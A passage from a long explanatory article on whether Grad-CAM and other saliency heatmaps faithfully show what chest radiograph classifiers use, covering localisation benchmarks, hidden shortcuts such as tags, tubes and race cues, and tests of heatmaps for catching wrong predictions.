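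The hit rate has the same problem. After interpolation, the brightest point lies at the centre of a cell, and a tube that crosses the cell at a random position covers the centre only about one time in seven. Even if the network depended entirely on the tube and the heatmap picked the right cell every time, most cases would count as misses. The measured rate may be higher than one in seven because pacemakers are wider and easier to hit.

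Saporta's team measured the effect of size and shape with a separate regression for each feature. Going from the smallest example of a finding to the largest raised the IoU by 0.566. Going from the least to the most elongated example lowered it by 0.425, and going from the least to the most irregular lowered it by 0.256. Elongation is the ratio of the longer side to the shorter side of the tightest rectangle around the finding, and irregularity is the share of that rectangle that the finding leaves empty. These effects overlap because each regression included only one feature. A chest tube, for example, is thin, elongated and irregular.

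The number of separate areas of disease had no significant effect on IoU, but a radiologist who looked through the maps noticed that they often merged several areas into one large patch.

The team also asked whether more confident predictions had better maps. Across all findings, the rank correlation between the probability and the IoU was 0.285, which is weak and partly a result of the scoring. The team blanked any map whose probability was below a chosen cut-off, so a missed finding had an IoU of 0. A false alarm also scored 0 because there was no disease to overlap with. If confident predictions are more often right, the correlation will be positive even when the maps of correct predictions are equally good at every level of confidence.

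A narrower analysis avoids most of this problem by counting hits only on radiographs with an outlined finding. There, higher confidence was associated with better localisation for only four of the ten findings. The overall correlation therefore only weakly supports the team's suggestion that heatmaps may be safer to use when the network is confident.

### Two causes of a misplaced map

The study can't establish why a heatmap misses the disease, as Saporta's team concede. The heatmap may misrepresent the network, or the network may use something other than the disease. Combining the possibilities gives four cases:

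| | Faithful heatmap | Unfaithful heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the disease | Bright on the disease | Could be bright anywhere |
| Network uses something else | Usually bright elsewhere | Could be bright anywhere, including on the disease |

Three of the four cases can produce a misplaced map. The team's "nightmare scenario" is the top right case, in which researchers reject a sound network because of a bad heatmap. The bottom right case includes the invented map on the air pocket, which hid the network's dependence on the chest tube.

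Wienholt and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a heatmap method unrelated to the network scores better than one that shows what the network uses. In their imaginary collection, every radiograph with a fracture has a marker with the letter R, and every other radiograph has one with an L. A network learns to tell them apart by the letter. One heatmap method correctly highlights the marker every time, so it never hits a fracture. Another highlights random bones and sometimes hits a fracture by luck, which gives it the higher hit rate.

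For a DenseNet-121, the ambiguity is smaller than it appears from the table. Because of its pooling head, a cell that is bright on a single network's map did raise the score, and the only uncertainty is which pixels were responsible. But a map averaged over the ensemble's ten networks can peak where none of the individual maps does.

*MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that cuts a 512-pixel radiograph into 64 square patches, scores each patch separately with the same EfficientNetV2-S, and averages the 64 scores. No information passes between patches before the averaging, so each patch's score depends only on the pixels inside it. On the ten CheXlocalize findings, the network's mean AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S.

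If unfaithful heatmaps were the main reason for poor localisation, this design should have closed most of the gap to the radiologists. It closed only part of it:

| Finding | Radiologists | Patch scores | Grad-CAM on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.269 | 0.376 |
| Atelectasis | 0.870 | 0.389 | 0.406 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.718 | 0.372 | 0.308 |
| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.668 | 0.272 |
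| Mean of all ten findings | 0.814 | 0.485 | 0.376 |

The enlarged heart is the clearest example of a map that reflects what the network uses but misses the radiologist's outline. Wienholt and colleagues explain that radiologists mark the whole heart, whereas heatmaps typically highlight the edges that best distinguish an enlarged heart from a normal one. Using the edges is sensible because the middle of a large heart looks much like the middle of a small one. The brightest point can then fall just outside the outline even if the network has not used a shortcut, so low localisation does not prove that the map is unfaithful or the network unsound.

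Researchers can use an expert's outline, without a heatmap, to help separate the two causes. They fill in the outlined disease with healthy-looking tissue, as in the mammogram experiment, and run the network again. If the probability hardly changes, the network had enough evidence outside the outline, regardless of where the heatmap was bright.

### Clinicians' ratings of correct predictions

Asking clinicians to rate heatmaps takes less work than collecting outlines, and it tends to give more favourable results. *PulmoX-Net* describes a network that sorts chest radiographs into nine broad categories, such as "normal" and "mediastinal changes". Clinicians reviewed 100 of its Grad-CAM maps and gave them a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. They judged that 93% of the maps focused completely or partly on the lungs or thorax, that 95% matched the expected abnormality completely or partly,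 and that 9% showed the network responding to an artefact.

These figures measure localisation differently from CheXlocalize. A partial match counts as a success, and the clinicians judged each map directly instead of comparing it with an outline drawn beforehand. The paper doesn't explain what "expected abnormality" means for a normal chest, although normal chests made up a fifth of the test set. It reports that 95 maps matched the abnormality but only 93 focused on the lungs or thorax, so at least two must have matched the abnormality without focusing on the lungs or thorax. That may be a matter of wording, but it suggests that the categories were loose.

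The choice of cases matters more, since all 100 maps came from correct predictions. The network classified 89.23% of its 1,347 test images correctly, so about 1,202 predictions were right and 145 were wrong. Suppose that 95% of all the correct predictions had a plausible map. The review is then compatible with both of these extremes:

| Maps of the wrong predictions | Plausible maps, prediction right | Plausible maps, prediction wrong | Share of plausible maps with a right prediction |
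|---|---|---|---|
| All implausible | 1,142 | 0 | 100% |
| All plausible | 1,142 | 145 | 89% |

The 95% figure is consistent with both cases. In the first, a plausible map would guarantee a correct prediction. In the second, a doctor would learn nothing from it, because 89% of the predictions were right anyway.

Leaving out the network's errors can also change how well the maps appear to localise disease. For the DenseNet-121 in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the hit rate on CheXpert was 0.541 for all outlined findings but 0.687 for those the network had flagged. For the vision transformer in the same study, the hit rate fell from 0.368 for all findings to 0.151 for flagged ones. Readers therefore can't correct for the selection by assuming it always makes the maps look better.

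Selection can even decide which method wins. Wienholt and colleagues calculated the IoU once for true positives only and once with false positives and false negatives included:

| Method | True positives only | With both kinds of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.052 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Patch scores | 0.164 | 0.056 |
| Patch scores × probability | 0.168 | 0.069 |

Here, an outline drawn from the heatmap counts as a positive result, so a false positive is an outline on a patient without the disease. False positives and false negatives both have an IoU of 0. The Grad-CAM methods overlap better with the disease when both outlines exist, but the patch scores multiplied by the network's probability do best overall. The results in the second column depend on both drawing an outline in the right patients and drawing it in the right place, which is closer to what a doctor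 would experience. The first column is a purer measure of localisation, and Saporta's team chose it for their main comparison so that the network's classification errors would not count against the heatmaps.

### When to train a network on outlines

To show a doctor where the disease is, a network trained on locations is usually better than a heatmap. A detection network learns from boxes and returns boxes, as *Using Large Language Models To Translate Machine Results To Human Results* (2025) describes for YOLO and Faster R-CNN, two widely used designs. A segmentation network learns from outlines and labels each pixel as diseased or not. In the comparison by Arun and colleagues, networks trained in these ways located pneumothorax and pneumonia better than every heatmap method. Gosai and colleagues point out that regulators also place computer-aided diagnosis and computer-aided detection in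 separate categories.

The case for a network that draws boxes around findings is strongest for lung nodules, small pneumothoraces and the tips of tubes, because the heatmap's grid is too coarse to locate them precisely. It is weaker for an enlarged heart, where a box adds little because doctors already know where the heart is.

The cost of drawing outlines is still the obstacle to training a network on them. CheXlocalize has a public development set of 234 radiographs with 643 outlines, which is enough to check a heatmap method but small for training a network on ten findings. Where no outlines exist, a heatmap can suggest roughly where a large finding is, or serve as a first draft of an outline for a radiologist to correct. Developers can test these drafts on a few hundred outlined cases, including cases the classifier got wrong.

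If a hospital displays a classifier's probability next to a box from a separate detection network, however, the box shows where the detector found disease, not what the classifier used. The detector may also rely on shortcuts of its own. If most of the pneumothoraces in its training data had a chest tube nearby, it could learn to detect the tube and draw the box around the air next to it. The box would be in the right place and useful to the doctor, but the detector might miss the same pocket of air in a patient without a tube.

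## Whether heatmaps reveal shortcuts

A network can use a shortcut even if its heatmaps localise well, and poor localisation doesn't prove that it uses one. Heatmaps have still given researchers reason to suspect shortcuts in real networks. How useful they are for this depends on the kind of shortcut and on what the researchers do after seeing the maps.

### COVID-19 detectors

During the pandemic, several papers reported networks that detected COVID-19 very accurately on chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out why. They suspected what they call worst-case confounding, where all the positive cases come from one collection and all the negative ones from another. A network that recognised only the collection would reach an AUROC of 1 on held-out images without learning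 anything about the disease. At a new hospital, where both groups of patients are imaged on the same machines, its AUROC would drop to about 0.5.

DeGrave and Janizek used several kinds of evidence. According to a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School, where they worked, the networks' accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted the left and right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, sometimes along with the lungs and sometimes instead of them. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they also transformed radiographs with generative networks and edited some by hand.

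The fall in accuracy is strong evidence that the networks depended on something that didn't carry over to other hospitals, but it doesn't identify what that was. The saliency maps supplied candidates, but a bright corner could have several causes, as with Zech and colleagues' network. Generated images narrow the list by showing what changes when a negative radiograph is redrawn to look positive, though several features usually change together. Of the four methods, only editing by hand can establish that a prediction depends on a particular marker or border, because it can alter that feature and leave everything else as it was.

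Both articles refer to saliency maps in general, so the success isn't specific to Grad-CAM. It also took many maps. In the Allen School's article, Janizek warns that a network may appear to behave well on a handful of radiographs, and that the problems become clear only over many.

### Planted shortcuts

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts a real network uses, so it is impossible to count how many the heatmaps fail to show. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) does this with CheXpert radiographs and networks that detect an enlarged heart, using three artefacts that resemble real ones: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanting cover over the lower part of the image.

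They added one of these artefacts to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images and to none of the negative ones, then trained a ResNet-50 on each version. The test images contained the artefact at the same rate as the training images. The AUROC rose with the share of positive images that had the artefact and almost reached 1 at 100%, so a developer who looked only at the AUROC would have chosen the network with the worst shortcut.

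Sun and colleagues scored each explanation method in two ways. The first, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact's pixels that fall in the brightest 10% of the heatmap. The second is the correlation between a radiograph's heatmaps with and without the artefact, which should be low if the network depends on the artefact. For both scores, they used only radiographs where adding the artefact flipped the prediction, up to 100 per test.

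Sun and colleagues applied five methods, including Grad-CAM, to the ResNet-50. SHAP was the best of the five, and they recommend it for checking networks like theirs. It did extremely well on the tag but struggled with the bright lines. They report that the gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, performed poorly, but they don't discuss Grad-CAM's results separately. Guided backpropagation had similar confounder sensitivity whether or not the training images had contained the artefact. Attri-Net, a separate network designed to base its predictions on readable maps, gave the most balanced results and was the only method to mark the lines in a way a person could interpret.

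For Grad-CAM, part of the problem may be the coarse grid. On a 7×7 grid, the brightest 10% of the image is about five cells. That is enough to cover a small tag, but a line from top to bottom crosses seven cells, and two such lines cross 14. Even if the map highlighted exactly the right cells, all equally, the brightest 10% could cover only about 70% of one line or 35% of two. A person looking at the same map would see bright vertical bands and might well suspect the lines. A map with low confounder sensitivity can therefore still be useful for finding the shortcut.

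The tests with unaltered training images are also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues expect a sensitivity of 0 in these tests, because the network had no reason to learn the artefact. But they include only radiographs on which the artefact flipped the prediction, so the artefact affected the output. A faithful map could therefore mark it, particularly if it raised the score a lot. If the radiograph was already close to the decision threshold, a tiny effect would be enough to flip the prediction, and the map should hardly change.

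### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Sun and colleagues knew where the artefact was before they looked at the maps, but developers usually don't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference by planting shortcuts in radiographs of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each tied to a single class.

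To verify that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that lacked the cue and that the network had assigned to another class. They then added the cue and counted how many moved to the class it was tied to. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% of the images moved and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. This gave them pairs of networks whose heatmaps they could compare in three situations:

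| Images | Networks | Question |
|---|---|---|
| With the cue | Spurious | Does the map mark the cue? |
| Without the cue | Spurious and normal | Do the maps differ enough to raise suspicion? |
| With the cue | Normal and spurious | Does the map mark the cue even if the network ignores it? |

When the researchers knew what to look for, the heatmaps could show the tag and the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. On images without the cue, they didn't reliably distinguish the network that used it from the normal one. They also marked the cue in networks that didn't use it. Some of these false alarms may have the same cause as guided backpropagation's failure in the randomisation test, since a tag has sharp edges.

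In the second part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, while others saw one of two other kinds of explanation or only the predictions. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group that the network might rely on spurious cues, but not the other. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group detect the shortcut. In the warned group, only concept activation helped, and only for visible cues. This method measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined in advance.

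The two parts tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM, so the figures don't apply to it directly. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also dispute the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues.

One difficulty affects every kind of heatmap: a map can't be bright on a tag that isn't in the radiograph, however much the network depends on tags in other radiographs. Suppose 5% of a hospital's radiographs have a tag. Five randomly chosen example maps then have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one tagged radiograph, and 50 maps have a 92% chance. A figure with a few examples will usually miss a rare shortcut even if every map in it is faithful.

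Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose images that contain the suspected cue and to compute the map for the class that the cue favours. Suppose a tag appears mostly on radiographs of healthy patients, so the network learns to lower the pneumonia score when the tag is present. Ordinary Grad-CAM sets negative contributions to zero, so the pneumonia map would not show the tag. A network with one sigmoid output per finding may have no "healthy" output to map instead. The developer would then have to reverse the sign of the gradients, or display a CAM with its negative values kept, to see the tag.

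### Race and insurance type

Unlike tags, tokens and tubes, some cues have no specific location in the image. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in the final version of *Reading Race*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest radiographs from hospitals outside the training data, the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the hospital and the racial group. Radiologists generally consider this task impossible for people.

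Five radiologists examined the networks' Grad-CAM maps and found no region that consistently informed the predictions. The researchers then covered the bright regions and ran the networks again. The AUROC was still above 0.86 in the preprint and at least 0.67 in the published version. Both are better than chance, so the covered regions did not hold all the evidence.

They also divided each radiograph into a 3×3 grid and trained new networks on images with one of the nine patches blacked out, or on a single enlarged patch. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on insurance type, but kept the single patch at its original size. Their networks distinguished patients with private insurance from those with public insurance, using only radiographs labelled "no finding", without devices, from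 patients under 65. A DenseNet-121 reached an AUROC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR. Their patch experiments used another network, MedMamba, which reached 0.668 on whole images.

| Prediction | AUROC with one patch removed | AUROC with only one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Race (White or other) | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Insurance (private or public) | 0.651 to 0.667 | 0.592 to 0.638 |

In both studies, performance hardly depended on which patch was removed. When given only one patch, the models predicted race better from the upper parts of the image than from the bottom row, and predicted insurance best from the top left patch and worst from the bottom right. The evidence is therefore spread over the image, and the patches contain largely the same information. The small differences between removed patches in the insurance study may be chance, since an AUROC near 0.67 on 3,628 test images has an uncertainty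 of about ±0.02.

Gichoya and colleagues also removed kinds of information rather than regions of the image. A Fourier transform splits an image into gradual changes in brightness, which carry the broad shapes, and sharp ones, which carry edges and fine texture. Networks trained on only the gradual changes predicted race well until the images were very blurred. Networks trained on only the sharp changes could still predict race when the radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Predictions were also better than chance on images of 4×4 pixels, which have only 16 brightness values and no texture.

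Limiting the brightness of the bones made little difference, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.945 for Black patients in two collections. Body mass index alone gave 0.55, and the disease labels gave at most 0.61. The researchers could not identify any single feature responsible. The cue seems to exist in several forms, any of which may be enough for a network that has learned to use it.

### Why "where" doesn't answer "what"

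This difficulty arises partly because a CAM adds up all the channels in each cell. Suppose one channel responds to white patches in the lung, another responds to the grain of a particular scanner, and both have a weight of 1. A cell with 4 in the first channel and 0 in the second gets a CAM value of 4, and so does a cell with 0 and 4. The map shows where the network responded but not what it responded to, so a bright lung could come from signs of pneumonia or from the scanner's grain.

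The individual channels still hold this information, which is why Pahde and colleagues search for artefacts in the feature maps instead of the heatmaps. But a DenseNet-121 has 1,024 channels at this stage, and few are likely to have meanings as clear as those of the two in the example.

A cue that is present everywhere can also vanish from the map. Take a 2×2 grid and a bias of 0. A lesion adds 1 to the top left cell, and in one of two radiographs a texture typical of the scanner adds 3 to every cell:

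| Radiograph | CAM, top row | CAM, bottom row | Score | Probability | Map rescaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion only | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Lesion and texture | 4, 3 | 3, 3 | 3.25 | 0.96 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The texture supplies 3 of the 3.25 points in the second score, or 92%. Yet the two finished heatmaps are identical and show only the lesion, because rescaling from the minimum to the maximum subtracts anything that is the same in every cell. A doctor would find the map plausible, and it would count as a hit against an expert's outline, but it would hide nearly all of the evidence behind the prediction. Dividing by the maximum without subtracting the minimum would give 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, and the high values across the whole map might lead a reader to question it.

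Textures in real radiographs are rarely equally strong across the image. The network may detect grain more easily over soft tissue than over bone, and a change in exposure may most affect the feature maps that respond to the border of the heart. The heatmap then outlines anatomy, and a reader naturally assumes that the network is using the anatomy rather than the grain or exposure.

The insurance study illustrates the risk. Chen and colleagues suggest from the patch results that bone density, soft tissue or blood vessels in the upper and middle chest may carry traces of stress, nutrition and access to healthcare. They accept that positioning, exposure or calibration could also be responsible. The patch results fit both explanations, since the upper chest contains both the anatomy and the effects of how a technician took the picture. Chen and colleagues argue that differences between hospitals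 can't fully explain the result, because it was strongest in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from one hospital. But one hospital can have several scanners, and Zech and colleagues' network told apart two departments of the same hospital without error.

The same applies to race. Chen and colleagues cite later work by Salamata Konate and others, who used saliency methods to localise racial features on chest radiographs. A consistent location would tell researchers where to measure, but they would still have to find out whether the network responds to the shape, density or texture of the tissue there.

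### What interventions add

An intervention changes the suspected cue and measures the effect on the prediction. The simplest is to cover or remove a tag and run the same network again. This can show that a particular prediction depended on the tag, although fillers cause the same problems here as in deletion tests. If the probability stays the same, the network may have ignored the tag or had enough other evidence, as the race networks did after researchers covered the bright regions.

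The opposite experiment is to add the cue to images that lack it, as Adebayo and colleagues did to classify their networks. For a chest X-ray network, a developer could paste a hospital's token onto 1,000 unflagged radiographs and count the new flags. If 300 appear, the token alone is enough to change the network's answer for 30% of them. Pasting a token is easier than erasing one, because the developer doesn't have to fill in the tissue underneath. Both experiments require a suspected cue, and a heatmap is one way to find one.

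Researchers can't cover a cue such as texture, but they can alter it throughout the image. The result depends on whether they also retrain the network. When Gichoya and colleagues added noise to the test images only, the AUROC for race was 0.74 to 0.80, and blurring gave 0.64 to 0.72. The AUROC may have dropped because the network had lost its cue or because it had never seen such images. Training on the altered images removes the second possibility, but it tests whether any usable information is left for a new network. The drawings of organ shapes and outlines in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* contain no texture or exposure, so a network that still recognises the source collection from them must be using shape or something that the drawing software introduced.

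Retraining without a known cue can show whether a network needs it, as it did for the pacemakers in Bhave and colleagues' study. The new network may find another shortcut, however. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, met this problem with 2,678 radiographs from eight sources. They trained networks to distinguish COVID-19, other lung opacities and normal chests, some on whole radiographs and some on images in which everything except the lungs was black. The best F1 score for COVID-19 was 0.94 on whole images and 0.83 on the lungs alone. (F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.)

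The researchers made heatmaps mainly because the whole images had unexpectedly done better. For each class, they combined the Grad-CAM maps of the test images. On whole radiographs, the combined maps were bright on printed annotations. The researchers suspect that the network was helped by labels such as "AP Portable", which appear on images of patients too ill to stand.

The maps of the lungs-only networks followed the shape of the lungs, and Teixeira and colleagues consider these networks more reliable despite their lower score. The maps only weakly support this, because the rest of each image was black. The researchers also trained networks to name the source of a radiograph, and the best average F1 for the two main sources was 0.93 on whole images and 0.78 on the lungs alone. Most COVID-19 images came from one source and most normal ones from another, so the source networks could partly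 have been recognising the disease, but the diagnostic networks could also have been recognising the source. All 503 COVID-19 images came from three sources, which contributed only 156 other images. A rule that called every image from these three sources COVID-19 would have an F1 of 0.87 on the whole collection, slightly better than the 0.83 of the lungs-only diagnostic networks on their test images. Neither the scores nor the maps can show that the diagnostic networks learned the disease.

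Testing a network at another hospital can expose its reliance on a shortcut that nobody has thought of, but only if the shortcut stops working there. Chest tubes look much the same everywhere, and race remained predictable at new hospitals, so a network could rely on either one and keep its accuracy.

The outside data must also come from separate sources. Teixeira and colleagues put the COVID-19 images from one source in one half of their data and those from two other sources in the other half, then trained on each half and tested on the other. The lungs-only networks had F1 scores of up to 0.77 and 0.70. However, as the researchers acknowledge, each half also included 1,000 images without COVID-19 from the same RSNA collection. Labelling every image from outside that collection as COVID-19 would have given F1 scores of 0.84 on one half and 0.90 on the other. The networks scored lower than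 this, but the test couldn't have exposed a network that used this shortcut.

In *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift*, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested five methods for correcting shortcuts in networks that classify four diseases. The methods could reduce unfair differences between demographic groups on the original data, but the improvement often disappeared at five other hospitals.

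A network can hold information about a cue without using it. *Reading Race* trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease, then froze its feature maps and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The new layer reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the group. The feature maps therefore contained information about race, but the original final layer may have given it little weight. Chen and colleagues likewise state that they did not show that insurance type biases the diagnosis of disease.

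A developer could find out whether a network uses a tag by adding or removing the tag and watching the disease probability. Nobody knows how to change only the racial information in a radiograph, so for race developers can only compare the network's errors between groups of patients. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits by race, sex and age. An audit can show that a network misses more disease in one group, but not whether the network recognised the group or something else caused the difference.

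## Whether heatmaps help to catch wrong predictions

Developers look for shortcuts across many radiographs, but a doctor must decide whether to believe a single flag. A heatmap can help if the maps of wrong flags look different from those of correct ones and the doctor acts on the difference. According to Harvard Medical School, practices that use AI to read chest X-rays already use saliency maps for quality assurance.

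### A test at three hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether the maps differ. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH radiographs, then tested both networks on 25,554 other radiographs from the NIH, Stanford (CheXpert) and two hospitals in Hanoi (VinDr-CXR). Each network made 303,768 decisions, covering up to 12 findings per radiograph.

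The researchers first measured how well the maps located findings. On the Stanford findings that radiologists had also marked, the hit rate was 0.888 for the radiologists, 0.575 for the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps and 0.381 for the transformer's. The DenseNet's rate ranged from 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the NIH to 0.053 for pleural thickening in Hanoi.

For a new patient, a hospital has no expert's outline, so the researchers used a measure that software can calculate by itself, called anatomical enrichment:

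E = (share of the heatmap inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

A segmentation network finds the lungs and heart, and the chest region is a slightly enlarged outline around them. Suppose this region covers half of a radiograph and contains 80% of the heatmap's total value. The enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which is close to the DenseNet's median. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1, and a map entirely inside this chest region has an enrichment of 2. Dividing by the region's share of the image adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. If the chest covered 70% of the image, an evenly spread map would have 70% of its value inside the chest instead of 50%, but its enrichment would still be 1.

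Enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility. It matches the quick check of whether a map is inside the chest, so a map on a chest tube could score as high as one on a pocket of air. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that other measures, such as how much several heatmap methods disagree, might give different results.

### Telling correct flags from wrong ones

The researchers compared enrichment with two measures of the network's confidence. The decision margin is the distance between the network's output and the threshold, in units of the score. With a threshold of 0.5, a probability of 0.90 has a margin of 2.2 and a probability of 0.52 has a margin of 0.08. The mirror test compares the probabilities for a radiograph and its mirror image, which should be similar if confidence is high. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model on half of the NIH test patients, once with these two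 measures combined and once with enrichment added.

The table gives the AUROC of each measure for separating correct flags from wrong ones:

| Network | Hospital | Enrichment | Margin | Margin and mirror test | The same with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| | Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| | Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
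| Vision transformer | NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| | Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| | Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

For the DenseNet at the NIH, enrichment did slightly worse than guessing. The margin, which needs no heatmap, did better in every row. Adding enrichment to the confidence measures barely changed the AUROC or lowered it, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for both networks at every hospital.

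Some of the "wrong" NIH flags are probably real findings that the text mining missed, and their maps should look like those of correct flags. This could hide a difference between the maps of correct and wrong flags in the NIH data. It can't explain the Stanford results, where radiologists set the labels and enrichment was close to what guessing would give. However, Stanford had few cases of some findings, including only 16 of pneumothorax.

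In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42.1%, and keeping only the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share of wrong flags from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Grad-CAM may partly explain the transformer's results, because its maps were spread almost evenly over the image. The researchers therefore also used SHAP and LIME, which hides random parts of the image and fits a simple formula to the changes in the output. Enrichment calculated from these maps did no better for the transformer, with AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544. They did not try methods designed for transformers.

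Enrichment was more useful for detecting findings the network had missed. When the researchers refitted the statistical model with labels from the new hospital, enrichment raised the AUROC for this task by 0.024 for the DenseNet in Hanoi, 0.030 for the DenseNet at Stanford, and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. The statistical model fitted at the NIH did not produce these gains, so a hospital would need its own labelled cases to get them.

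### The reversal in Hanoi

For the DenseNet in Hanoi, enrichment alone reached an AUROC of 0.618, but adding it to the statistical model fitted at the NIH lowered the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646. Flags with more concentrated maps were wrong a little more often at the NIH, so the fitted weight on enrichment was slightly negative. In Hanoi such flags were more often right, so the weight had the wrong sign. Refitting the model with Hanoi's labels made the weight positive, but the gain was only 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024.

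Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings. For example, suppose a network flags an enlarged heart 100 times, always with an enrichment of 1.9, and infiltration 100 times, always with an enrichment of 1.4. Within either finding, enrichment can't distinguish correct flags from wrong ones. But if 80 of the heart flags and 20 of the infiltration flags are correct, enrichment has an AUROC of 0.80 over all 200 flags. At another hospital, where 20 of the heart flags and 80 of the infiltration flags are correct, the AUROC is 0.20.

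The real figures fit this explanation. The DenseNet's most concentrated maps were those for enlarged hearts, with a median enrichment of 1.94 at both sites. Enlarged hearts made up 3% of the flags at the NIH but 15% in Hanoi. Within single findings, the median AUROC of enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. A doctor who learned from experience to trust concentrated maps might have learned only that flags for enlarged hearts are usually right at that hospital.

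Differences in the maps between hospitals also did not match differences in accuracy. In Hanoi, the DenseNet's maps were less concentrated on the chest than at the NIH for four of ten findings and more concentrated for none. Yet the network ranked patients better in Hanoi, with an average AUROC of 0.893 across the ten findings, compared with 0.829 at the NIH. A hospital that monitors its heatmaps might notice a change but not be able to tell whether the predictions had become worse.

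### Why a false alarm can have a plausible map

With a pooling head, the cells of a CAM add up to a multiple of the score minus its bias. A confident false alarm therefore has as much total evidence on its map as an equally confident correct flag for the same finding. The total doesn't determine where the evidence lies, so the location could still have revealed the error. For flagged findings, enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin and so added new information, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was right.

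False alarms often occur because something in the chest resembles the disease. For example, a skin fold can cast a line on the radiograph that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung. If the network responds to this line, the heatmap is bright near the chest wall, where a doctor would expect a pneumothorax. The map correctly shows what the network used, and the location is plausible, so one has to look at the radiograph itself to discover the mistake.

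A doctor can do this, and can also judge a map by more than whether it lies inside the chest. The study by Chapagai and colleagues included no readers, so it doesn't show how radiologists would use the maps.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The Hospitalist describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), who recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each a cause.

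Each clinician was to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Of the 457 clinicians, 226 also saw explanations on the image, and the other 231 saw only the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

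| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped a little or not at all. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have failed to recover more than a third of the accuracy lost to the biased model.

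According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Like the invented map on the chest tube, these maps exposed the shortcut, but the clinicians' accuracy still fell by about nine points. In the article, Jabbour calls for better tools to explain a model's decisions to clinicians in terms they can understand.

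In the three-hospital study, the maps of wrong flags mostly looked normal, so there was little for a reader to notice. The maps in this study did look wrong, but seeing them did not help the clinicians much.

### Boxes and example images

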